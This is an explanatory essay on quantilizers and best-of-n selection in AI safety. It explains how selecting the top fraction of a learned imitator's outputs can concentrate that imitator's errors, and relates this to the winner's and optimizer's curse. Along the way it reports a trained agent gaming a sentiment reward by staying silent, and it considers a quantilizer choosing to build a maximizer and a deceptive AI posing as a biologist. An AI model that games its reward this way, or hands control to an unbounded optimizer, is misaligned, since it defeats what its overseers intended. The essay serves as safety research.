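# Selecting from a learned imitator: how top-quantile choice picks out the imitator's errors

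## Quantilizers and the imitators they select from

A quantilizer is an agent that picks its action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed it in a 2015 paper as a safer alternative to a maximizer, which always takes the best-scoring action. A maximizer can cause harm if its score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of the work, gives the example of a program built to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Nobody knows how to write a score that covers everything people care about, so any real system uses a proxy utility, a number U(a) for each action a that only approximates what people want.

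This section uses the example of a restaurant owner who wants a better reputation, where U is the restaurant's average online rating a month from now. The owner has three options. Improving the food raises the rating a little, asking satisfied customers for reviews raises it more, and buying fake reviews raises it most. Suppose 60% of owners in this position would improve the food, 39% would ask their customers for reviews, and 1% would buy fake ones.

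A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps the top half of that distribution, counting down from the highest U. The top half takes in all of the 0.01 for fake reviews, all of the 0.39 for asking customers, and 0.10 out of the 0.60 for better food. Divide each by 0.5 so that they sum to one, and the quantilizer buys fakes 2% of the time, asks customers 78% of the time and improves the food 20% of the time. At q = 0.1 it buys fakes 10% of the time and asks customers in the remaining 90%. At q = 0.01 it always buys fakes, just as a maximizer would, and at q = 1 it simply behaves like a randomly chosen owner. (When several actions tie at the cut-off, some rule has to split what is left of the fraction between them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses a tidy one, which shares it out in proportion to the base probabilities.)

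### The 1/q bound

Taylor's central result limits the expected harm from a quantilizer. If every action does some amount of harm, zero or greater, that U doesn't measure, then a q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing an action from the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most 10 times that of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most 100 times.

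A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying this inequality by the action's harm and summing over all actions proves the bound. If buying fake reviews does 100 units of harm and the other two actions do none, the owners cause 1 unit of harm in expectation and the 0.1-quantilizer causes 10. The example meets the bound exactly because the highest-scoring action does all the harm.

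Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected U. If a strategy gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, the guarantee fails when all the hidden cost lies on that action. The guarantee therefore caps each action at 1/q times its base probability, and a quantilizer maximizes expected U under that cap by raising the best-scoring actions to it first.

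The guarantee also has limits unrelated to imitation. It bounds hidden costs but not the loss of hidden benefits. If the discarded actions did some good that U missed, the quantilizer gives up that good, and the theorem doesn't limit how much is lost. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes ten times in a row at q = 0.1 and the consequences build on one another, its expected cost can reach 10^10 times the base's, unless its designers treat the whole sequence as one action and quantilize once. Finally, the bound is a multiple of the base's expected cost, so it is useful only when that cost is small. If most of that cost comes from catastrophes too rare to appear in any records, nobody knows how large the bound is.

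### Best-of-n

Exact quantilization requires a complete list of actions with their probabilities. No such list exists for plans written in ordinary language, so the usual substitute is best-of-n, which draws n samples from the base distribution, scores each one with U, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on how best-of-n goes wrong, distinguishes the proxy score used to select a sample from the true utility, and defines the procedure's value as the average true utility of the selected samples.

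The same paper rewrites that value in terms of rank. Let u be a response's rank within the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n gives rank u a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the weight rises smoothly towards 10 at the top, and about 65% of winners come from the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a flat weight of 10 across the top tenth and zero below it. Best-of-n is therefore like a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff and q roughly equal to 1/n. The same cap applies, since no action can become more than n times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In the restaurant example, best-of-10 buys fake reviews 9.6% of the time, and the 0.1-quantilizer does so 10% of the time. Drawing a thousand samples and choosing at random among the best hundred gives a sharper cutoff.

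Selection strength measures how small the kept fraction q is, and is expressed either as 1/q or as its natural logarithm, ln(1/q), in nats. Keeping the top tenth is 2.3 nats of selection, and keeping the top hundredth is 4.6. Each further 2.3 nats requires ten times as many samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on Taylor's paper, gives this rapid growth in sampling as one reason to doubt that quantilizers can compete with training a larger model.

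### Why people, and why a model of people

Taylor's theorem holds for any base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, which gives every option the same probability. A uniform base is convenient in a proof but would be a poor choice for the restaurant. It would raise the base probability of fake reviews from one in a hundred to one in three, so a 0.1-quantilizer would buy them every time.

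The usual base distribution is human behaviour, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it. People do harmful things, but most of what they do is survivable, and we have long experience of the harm it does. People also tend to avoid harms that they forget to mention. Someone who writes a score for curing cancer may not think to penalize a plan that lowers cancer deaths by making another fatal disease more common (MIRI's example), but hardly anyone would carry out such a plan, so its probability in the base distribution is tiny. If a quantilizer that keeps only the top millionth of human plans caused some disaster in half of its runs, people left to themselves would have to choose plans leading to that disaster at least once in every two million attempts, which seems implausibly often for many disasters.

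All of this assumes that someone can sample from the human distribution, H. H gives the true probability that the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour serves as the example, would take each action. Nobody can write H down. Developers have only a finite record of what people did, and it contains few examples of the rare actions that matter for selection. If 1% of restaurant owners buy fake reviews, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 includes none who do. Developers also can't collect a million new plans from people for every new task.

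So developers train a model on the record and sample from it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the obvious way to do this with a language model, which is to train it on human text and then prompt it with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by that person's description of how they intend to do it. Each completion is one draw from the base, and best-of-n selects among the draws. The prompt is itself a problem because it fits a person who wrongly believes himself to be good just as well.

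A model that stands in for H in this way is an imitator, M. The standard training method adjusts M to maximize the log probability it gives the demonstrations. The log loss for a demonstrated action a is −ln M(a), which is 0.94 nats if M(a) is 0.39 and 4.6 nats if M(a) is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss, and with unlimited data that average would be lowest when M equals H, which is why the method works as well as it does. With limited data, M has to fill the gaps by generalizing, and how it does so depends on the architecture, the training procedure and whatever else was in the data. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of text, including strings that no person would ever write.

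### Measuring the gap between M and H

Suppose the imitator of restaurant owners is slightly wrong. It gives fake reviews a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the other two actions slightly lower probabilities than it should.

| Action (highest U first) | H | M | M/H | 0.1-quantilizer on H | 0.1-quantilizer on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy fake reviews | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
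| Ask customers for reviews | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Improve the food | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The overstatement ratio of an action is M(a)/H(a), the factor by which the imitator exaggerates the probability that a person takes it. For fake reviews, the ratio is 4. It has no upper limit, because it is infinite when people never take an action but M gives it a nonzero probability.

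The excess mass δ is the amount by which M's probability exceeds H's, summed over the actions where it does. Only fake reviews have an excess here, so δ = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The other two actions fall short by 0.01 and 0.02, which also total 0.03 because both columns sum to one. This quantity is called the total variation distance between M and H. It is also the largest difference between M and H in the probability of any event, so a single action drawn from this imitator is at most three percentage points more likely to lead to any given kind of outcome than a real owner's action.

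Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also measures how far apart two distributions are, but it depends on the direction. The divergence of M from H is the average of ln(M(a)/H(a)) over all actions, weighted by their probabilities in M, which is 0.026 nats here. Swapping M and H gives 0.017 nats. The second figure is the one that matters in training, because it equals the amount by which the average log loss on human demonstrations exceeds its minimum. That minimum is 0.72 nats in this example, since even a perfect model cannot tell which owner will do what. A fourfold exaggeration of the worst action has therefore raised the loss by a little over 2%, and a developer watching the training curve would have no particular reason to notice.

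### Which distribution the bound is about

The last two columns of the table show that a 0.1-quantilizer buys fake reviews 10% of the time on H and 40% of the time on M. The 40% is consistent with Taylor's theorem, since M itself buys fakes 4% of the time and the quantilizer raises that tenfold. But the owners buy fakes only 1% of the time, so the total increase over H is fortyfold. The two factors multiply because the quantilizer can raise the probability of an action by 1/q over M, and M may already have raised it over H by the overstatement ratio. When M gives some probability to an action that no person would take, the increase over H is not a finite multiple.

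So the 1/q bound holds relative to M, but the reason for trusting the base distribution was a fact about people and concerns H. How much of the guarantee carries over depends on the overstatement ratio for the selected actions, which may well be the ones where it is largest. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that as the winning draws become less likely under the model, the chance grows that one of them comes from something other than a person, such as the model's impression of a deceptive AI posing as a helpful biologist.

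A reader had raised much the same worry earlier, in the comments under a newsletter summary of Taylor's paper, asking where the base distribution would come from. If the machine learning is very good, the reader argued, it will predict with near certainty what the human will do, and a quantilizer will have nothing left to choose between. If it is not so good, any departure from that confident prediction will reflect the learning algorithm more than the human. The respondent admitted to having no great answer, but suggested varying the circumstances (reordering the options, making the imagined person slightly colder, putting a random word in their head) and using the resulting spread of choices, because people often fail to take a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. Another contributor proposed giving up on human models and weighting actions by how little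 they disturb the world.

The first half of the reader's dilemma is less serious than it looks. H usually describes many people, or one person whose mood and circumstances are not in the model's input, so even a perfect imitator spreads its probability over several actions, as it would for the restaurant owners. The second half is harder to answer. If an imitator puts 99.9% on one ordinary action and the proxy utility ranks that action below all the others, a 0.001-quantilizer draws entirely from the remaining 0.1%. A few hundred demonstrations contain almost no information about how that 0.1% should be divided.

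## How selection changes the share of errors

An imitator's mistakes reach a quantilizer's output only if they fall within the fraction it keeps. In an example with four actions, people take action A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and they never take D. The imitator gives A, B and C almost exactly the right probabilities, but it also gives D a probability of 1%, taken from A and B. The excess mass δ is therefore 0.01. The proxy utility U ranks D best, then C, then B, then A.

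| Action (highest U first) | H | M | Output at q = 0.1 | Output at q = 0.02 | Output at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.386 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns use the exact definition of a quantilizer from *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). Without selection, D makes up 1% of the output. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer always picks D, an action no person would take. A quantilizer working from H would not pick D at any q, and at q = 0.01 it would always pick C.

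If D is instead ranked last and nothing else changes, the output at q = 0.1 is 10% C and 90% B, exactly what a quantilizer working from H would give. D disappears as soon as the quantilizer discards the worst hundredth of the distribution. The imitator, its δ and its training loss are the same in both versions.

### The share formula

A quantilizer keeps the part of the excess mass that lies in its top fraction, throws the rest away, and divides what it kept by q. If f is the fraction of the excess that lies in the top q, then

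share of excess mass after selection = δ × f / q.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a selected draw is an error is δf/q, where δ is the probability that a draw is an error, f is the probability that an error gets selected, and q is the probability that any draw gets selected. With D ranked first and q = 0.1, all of the excess is in the top tenth, so f = 1. With δ = 0.01, the share is 0.01 × 1 / 0.1, or 10%.

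Three cases mark out the range:

- If the errors are unrelated to U, the top q contains a fraction q of them. Then f = q and the share stays at δ.
- If all the errors are at the top, f is 1 until q drops below δ. From there on, the kept fraction is nothing but error. The share is the smaller of 1 and δ/q.
- If all the errors are at the bottom, f is 0 and so is the share, unless q is so close to 1 that the quantilizer keeps part of the bottom too.

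Most real imitators presumably fall between these cases. Selection raises the share of errors whenever f is greater than q, so when q is small, a small f is enough. If only 5% of the excess lies in the top hundredth of the ranking, a 0.01-quantilizer makes errors five times as common, even though it discards 95% of them.

The share can reach 100% only if people never take the overstated action. In the restaurant example, the imitator buys fake reviews with probability 0.04, while real owners do so with probability 0.01. A 0.04-quantilizer buys fake reviews every time, but the imitator's excess of 0.03 accounts for only three quarters of that output, and the share stays the same for any smaller q. In general, if the imitator overstates an action's probability by a factor of r, the erroneous share of that action is 1 − 1/r, which is 75% for a factor of 4 and 99% for a factor of 100.

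If D is ranked top, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens 63% of the time with 100 draws. An answer with probability 3/n or more appears among n draws over 95% of the time, so D needs 300 draws to reach that rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this rule to prove a lower bound on the loss from best-of-n, and this bound grows with both n and the error in the learned score.

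### What sampling does before any selection

Part of the problem already exists at q = 1. M gives the actions it overstates more probability than people do, so sampling from M favours them.

The overstatement ratio makes it possible to measure this. Average M(a)/H(a) over actions that people take, and the result is exactly 1, because weighting each ratio by H(a) leaves M(a), and the M(a) sum to one. (This assumes that people take every action at least occasionally.) Average the same ratio over actions drawn from the imitator, and the result is

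Σ M(a)²/H(a) = 1 + χ²(M‖H),

where the chi-squared divergence χ²(M‖H) is the sum of (M(a) − H(a))²/H(a) over all actions. To check the identity, expand the square. The three terms are Σ M²/H, −2 Σ M and Σ H, and the last two come to −2 and 1. Since χ² is never negative, the average ratio under M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for a perfect imitator.

For the restaurant owners, χ² is 0.091, nearly all of it from fake reviews, so the average ratio in unselected samples is 1.09. After selection at q = 0.1, fake reviews (ratio 4) make up 40% of the output and asking customers (ratio 0.97) makes up the other 60%, so the average ratio is 2.18. Sampling therefore accounts for 0.09 of the rise from 1 to 2.18, and selection for about 1.1.

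Selection changes the average ratio by exactly the covariance, over draws from M, between an action's ratio and its selection weight, which is 1/q for a kept action and 0 for a discarded one. If the ratio is independent of U, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 1.09 for any q. If U ranked fake reviews last, the covariance would be negative, and a 0.1-quantilizer's average ratio would be 0.97, which is better than plain imitation.

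In the four-action example, χ² is infinite because H(D) is zero. Yet the KL divergence of H from M, the quantity that training reduces, is only 0.01 nats. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this mismatch. A trusted policy (here H) and a new policy can both be as close as you like to the imitator in KL divergence while the new policy is infinitely far from the trusted one. The proof requires only one action that the trusted policy never takes but the imitator and the new policy both take with small probability.

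*renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, works with a family of measures that helps to explain how an imitator can be so close to H on one measure and so far on another. The Rényi divergence of order α, applied to M and H, is

D_α(M‖H) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln E_M[(M/H)^(α−1)],

where E_M is the average over draws from M. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence of M from H, 0.026 nats for the restaurant owners. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio, ln(1 + χ²), or 0.087 nats. As α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Low orders average a large error on a rare action away, and high orders don't. The post also shows that an agent which trades its score against the infinite-order divergence from a base distribution ends up as a quantilizer. With an imitator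 as the base, that limits the largest ratio between the output and M, but not the one between M and H.

The same arithmetic applies to how developers test imitators. The usual test measures how much probability a model gives to human data held back from training, so it averages over H. Actions such as D never appear in that test, however many examples it includes.

### Three kinds of erroneous action

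The effect of selection on an error depends on how the error scores, and a language model's errors vary widely in score.

Some errors are plain nonsense with a low score. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) propose treating a language model's next-word prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which puts a little probability on every word in the vocabulary. They call this mixture an idealization, but the reasoning behind it is solid enough. A language model that gives a word zero probability incurs an infinite loss if that word occurs, so it does better to give every word some probability. The four-action imitator has the same form, up to rounding, with 99% human behaviour and 1% D.

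Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the effect on text with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. Without smoothing, its text is coherent over short stretches. With uniform smoothing, the text turns into a string of unrelated words once the model draws a word its data doesn't support, because the resulting context isn't in the data either and the next word must also come from the smoothing distribution. The chance of an error also grows with the length of a plan. If each word has a 1% chance of coming from the smoothing distribution, a hundred-word plan has a 63% chance of containing at least one such word.

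LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured which sentences a model gives too much probability. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language and tested them on another 500,000. For each sentence they recorded ln(M/H), the logarithm of the overstatement ratio. The models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall without removing it. Some shortfall is unavoidable, since the average of ln(M/H) over draws from H is minus a KL divergence and can't be positive. The more telling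 result is that the models tended to overstate ill-formed sentences, which LeBrun and colleagues made by perturbing real ones, rather than common sentences. These models were the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the direction of the result will probably hold up better than its magnitude.

Garbled text ranks near the bottom under any reasonable score, so selection removes it. This benefit may explain why best-of-n has a good reputation for cleaning up a model's output.

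A second group of errors is nonsense that gets a high score. Cohen and colleagues produced a clear example by training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. An automatic classifier scored each of the student's replies between 0 and 1 for how positive it sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitator of human teachers, and the agent's KL divergence from it over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silence earned 0.5 as a neutral reply. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more silences into the transcript. With a budget of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

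Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the transcripts, and it judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 teaching conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If this reasonable guess about the data is right, the silent teacher is an overstated action, which rarely appears in ordinary sampling but which an optimizer can reach without moving far from the imitator. The agent here was a trained policy, not a quantilizer, but the budgets are comparable, since a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/22,000 of its base also moves 10 nats away from it.

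The errors also include competent plans that people would almost never choose. MIRI discusses an old objection to modest agents, that an agent content with a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. That is plausible for H, but nobody has measured this very small probability for M. Suppose people would hand over to a maximizer once in a billion plans, while the chance under the imitator is one in ten thousand. If U ranks this plan first, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 will always choose it.

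A developer can do less about this plan than about the silent teacher. A more accurate score would rate the silent teacher low, because silence is bad teaching and the classifier missed it. But the maximizer would deliver what U measures, so a U that predicted its own target better would rank the plan at least as high. Only a U that also counted the harm would rank it lower, and nobody knows how to write one. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that if a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, some hidden cost is consistent with perfectly adequate demonstrations and makes the strategy's expected performance arbitrarily bad. The theorem also applies to the unselected imitator, but that imitator takes D only 1% of the time, and selection raises this to 100%.

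But inhuman plans aren't always harmful. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do. If it learns to imitate a person filling in the grid, it will usually fail. Most of the excess mass is then on failed grids, which selection for solved puzzles throws out. An optimizer with a looser limit than the quantilizer's might solve the puzzle in a way no person would, and the puzzle's owner would probably be delighted. The share formula counts such a solution as an error because it measures departure from human behaviour, even though selection is sometimes meant to find solutions that people wouldn't produce.

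An imitator can have all three kinds at once, and then the total share of errors is a poor guide to safety. Suppose 20% of its output is garbled text at the bottom of the ranking and 0.1% is high-scoring error at the top. Keeping the best half cuts the share of errors from 20.1% to 0.2%. Keeping the best hundredth raises it to 10%, all of it high-scoring error. A developer who tries mild selection first will therefore see the share of errors fall, even though stronger selection would raise it again.

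### In what sense selection searches for mistakes

A quantilizer draws actions from M and sorts them by U. It never uses H, so its choices don't depend on which actions are the imitator's errors. If people really did take D 1% of the time, the imitator would be essentially perfect. The quantilizer's output would still be the same as in the table, with 10% D at q = 0.1, but essentially none of that output would be error.

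Selecting for high scores also selects for errors only to the extent that a high score is evidence of an error, which is the condition that f is greater than q. One reason to expect this is that an imitator sees few examples of unusually successful actions. Selection also can't separate errors from honest actions that are just as improbable and also score well. C and D, for example, both have a probability of 0.01 under M, and both score well. Similarly, the deceptive AI posing as a biologist in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* can look the same as a real biologist doing the best work of her life, which is what selection is meant to find. Nothing in M or U distinguishes the two, so cutting off improbable actions, as Hewitt and colleagues do with improbable words, would remove both or neither.

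Even when errors are unrelated to U and their share stays at δ, selection changes which errors remain. Suppose an imitator spreads its 1% of excess probability over a thousand equally likely erroneous actions, scattered evenly through the ranking. At q = 0.01, about ten of them remain, the ones with the highest scores, and they still make up 1% of the output. If higher-scoring errors also do more harm, selection raises the expected harm.

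All this depends on selecting after imitating. In his experiments, Carey selected first, ranking people's recorded attempts at a task by the proxy utility and then training a network to imitate only the top fraction. The recordings contain only actions that people took, so D cannot enter the selected set. The trained network still makes errors of its own, but no further selection by U concentrates them.

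Selecting recordings before training leaves less data to learn from. One of the tasks was Hopper, a simulated robot that should travel forward, with forward lean as the proxy. The top hundredth of its 3,835 recordings is about 38, yet the 0.01-quantilizer trained on them substantially outperformed a network that imitated all the recordings. On the other two tasks, a car stuck between two hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Selecting first also means that the quantilizer can only learn from plans that somebody has already carried out, which rules it out for the new tasks that made developers want an imitator.

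## The winner's curse and what carries over from it

The best-known case of selection favouring errors comes from the oil industry. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published a paper on auctions of drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the engineers' job was to prevent a repeat.

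Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out the engineers' argument. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, so the rights are worth about the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate that value. If the estimates are right on average but vary widely, the companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is usually one whose experts guessed too high. It either pays more than the tract is worth or makes less profit than it expected, and Thaler counts both as the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, models such auctions formally and finds that the engineers' claim holds much more generally.

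There is better evidence that winning bidders are disappointed than that they lose money outright. One study that Thaler reviews covered 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found that 62% were dry and that the average loss was $192,128 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less. In a classroom experiment, MBA students bid on jars that were each worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners overpaid by about $2 on average.

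### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens without rival bidders. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option would average out to its true value.

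The proof takes one line. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the one with the highest true value "best". Then

E[V(chosen)] ≥ E[V(best)] = μ(best) ≥ E[μ(chosen)].

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no option is better than the best one. The errors don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution. The overestimate is positive whenever the errors sometimes raise another option's estimate above the best option's.

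To see how large it gets, suppose that n options are equally good and that each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected overestimate is then the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the largest draw is

n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

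where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that a draw falls below x. One draw lands at x, the other n − 1 fall below it, and any of the n could be the one on top. The result is 0 for one option, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If a restaurant owner compares 100 equally good plans and the noise in each predicted rating has a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, the most promising plan will fall short of its prediction by about half a star.

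For large n, the overestimate is close to √(2 ln n), so it grows roughly with the square root of selection strength in nats. The approximation is poor for small n; for ten options, it gives 2.15.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. With three equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, and to 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

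*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the set had 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. The loops reused the same questions in every round, so these gaps reflect many selections rather than one.

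### Errors of value and errors of probability

The optimizer's curse comes from errors about how good an option is, while an imitator's errors are about how likely a person is to choose it. Either kind can occur without the other. If the restaurant owner knew next month's rating for each action exactly, no rating would fall short of its prediction, but a 0.1-quantilizer working from M would still buy fake reviews 40% of the time, compared with 10% for one working from H. If M equals H but the predicted ratings are noisy, the fourfold exaggeration of fake reviews disappears, but the actions with the highest predicted ratings still tend to fall short of them.

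The most important difference is that the optimizer's curse arises even when errors are unrelated to true values, whereas ranking actions by U favours the ones the imitator overstates only if they tend to score well. An estimate V is the true value plus an error, so selecting for a high V automatically selects for a high error. The imitator's error is not part of U, so if scores are unrelated to the overstatement, the overstated actions' share of the output stays at δ for every q.

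This difference supports the objection that the analogy is only verbal. A quantilizer doesn't choose actions because M gives them a high probability, and M(a) isn't an estimate of value that the chosen action can fall short of. On this view, the two effects have little in common except that both involve selection and errors.

The objection is too strong, because the same rule applies to noise in the score and to the overstatement ratio. Selection changes the average of each in proportion to its covariance with being selected. If the noise is independent, that covariance can't be negative, because a higher noise value raises the score and the chance of selection. That guarantee doesn't carry over to the overstatement ratio, whose covariance with selection can be positive, zero or negative.

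The guarantee does carry over to the sampling step, before U is involved, because M(a) contains the error and is also the probability of drawing the action. The average overstatement ratio is therefore at least as high over the imitator's actions as over people's. This is the winner's curse with probabilities in place of values, and it holds even if the errors are uncorrelated with U.

A developer also relies on M(a) for a safety guarantee. A developer who treats M as if it were H expects fake reviews at most ten times as often as real owners write them, but gets them forty times as often. The disappointment is therefore with the guarantee rather than with a rating.

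It is harder to discover that an imitator overestimated how likely a person is to choose an action than to discover an overestimated value. Someone can check a value by trying the option or scoring it again on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But carrying out an action doesn't show whether a person would have chosen it. Checking a claimed probability of one in ten thousand takes tens of thousands of new demonstrations, and selection may pick a different rare action each time.

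### When the score is learned too

The two errors often occur together because developers usually train U as well. For a language model, U is typically a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good a response is. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n with a reward model as subject to the winner's curse, since more samples mean more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates. They analyze errors in the reward, treating the language model as the reference to stay close to, and don't examine how far that model is from people.

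Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on grade-school maths problems, using a small Llama model to generate answers and a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 samples. The simple optimizer's curse can't explain that fall. Independent normal noise of the same size on every answer would make the winner's score more misleading as the number of samples grew, but it wouldn't make the winner worse. Yu and colleagues explain the fall by saying that the reward model is accurate only on typical responses and that larger samples contain more atypical ones.

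If U is noisier on unfamiliar actions, that alone can correlate an imitator's errors with very high scores. Suppose that all actions are equally good and every score is unbiased. Ordinary human actions make up 99% of the imitator's output, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are actions no person would take, and their noise has a standard deviation of 2 because the reward model has never seen anything like them. An ordinary action then has a 0.13% chance of scoring more than 3 above its true value, while an unfamiliar one has a 6.7% chance. As a result, unfamiliar actions make up about a third of the output of a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 500 actions, and nearly nine tenths if it keeps the top 1 in 4,000. The selected actions are worse than their scores imply, and far more than 1% of them are actions no person would take.

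Unfamiliar options can also mislead selection when there is little random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where a linear model predicts how well each level of a treatment works. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and treatments were randomly assigned in its data, yet the level it ranks highest achieves nothing. Few of the data lie near that level, so a large error there hardly affects the model's overall accuracy. The fourfold exaggeration of fake reviews was similarly hard to see in the imitator's training loss.

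### Why the two errors grow at different rates

Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in ten thousand to an action D that people never take, and U ranks D above everything else. Best-of-n then picks D whenever it appears among the samples. The table compares the chance of picking D with the expected overestimate for n equally good options.

| Samples (n) | Overestimate of value, in standard deviations of noise | Chance of picking D |
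|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | almost 100% |

Going from 10 to 1,000 samples roughly doubles the overestimate of value but raises the chance of picking D 95-fold. The overestimate grows slowly because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that ten times as many draws raise the maximum only a little. D already has the highest score, so it is picked whenever it is sampled. The chance of that is close to n times the probability of drawing D in a single sample until n approaches 10,000, and then it levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

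The two columns have different units, so the table doesn't show which error matters more. Even a 63% chance of D may do less harm than a few standard deviations of disappointment if D is merely odd, but a 1% chance may be far too high if D is a catastrophe.

Both growth rates also depend on assumptions. The overestimate of value grows much faster when the noise has heavier tails. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x², having a hundred times as many options makes the overestimate about ten times as large. The chance of picking an erroneous action grows in proportion to n only when such actions rank near the top.

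### Shrinkage and its counterpart for probabilities

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution describing how good options of this kind usually are, and uses it to adjust each estimate before choosing. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has noise variance σ², the expected true value given V is

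m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. With m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, an estimate of 2.5 shrinks to 1.25. If the prior and the noise model are right, the option with the highest adjusted estimate won't fall short of that estimate on average, because the adjusted figure is the best prediction given all the estimates, and those estimates determine which option is chosen.

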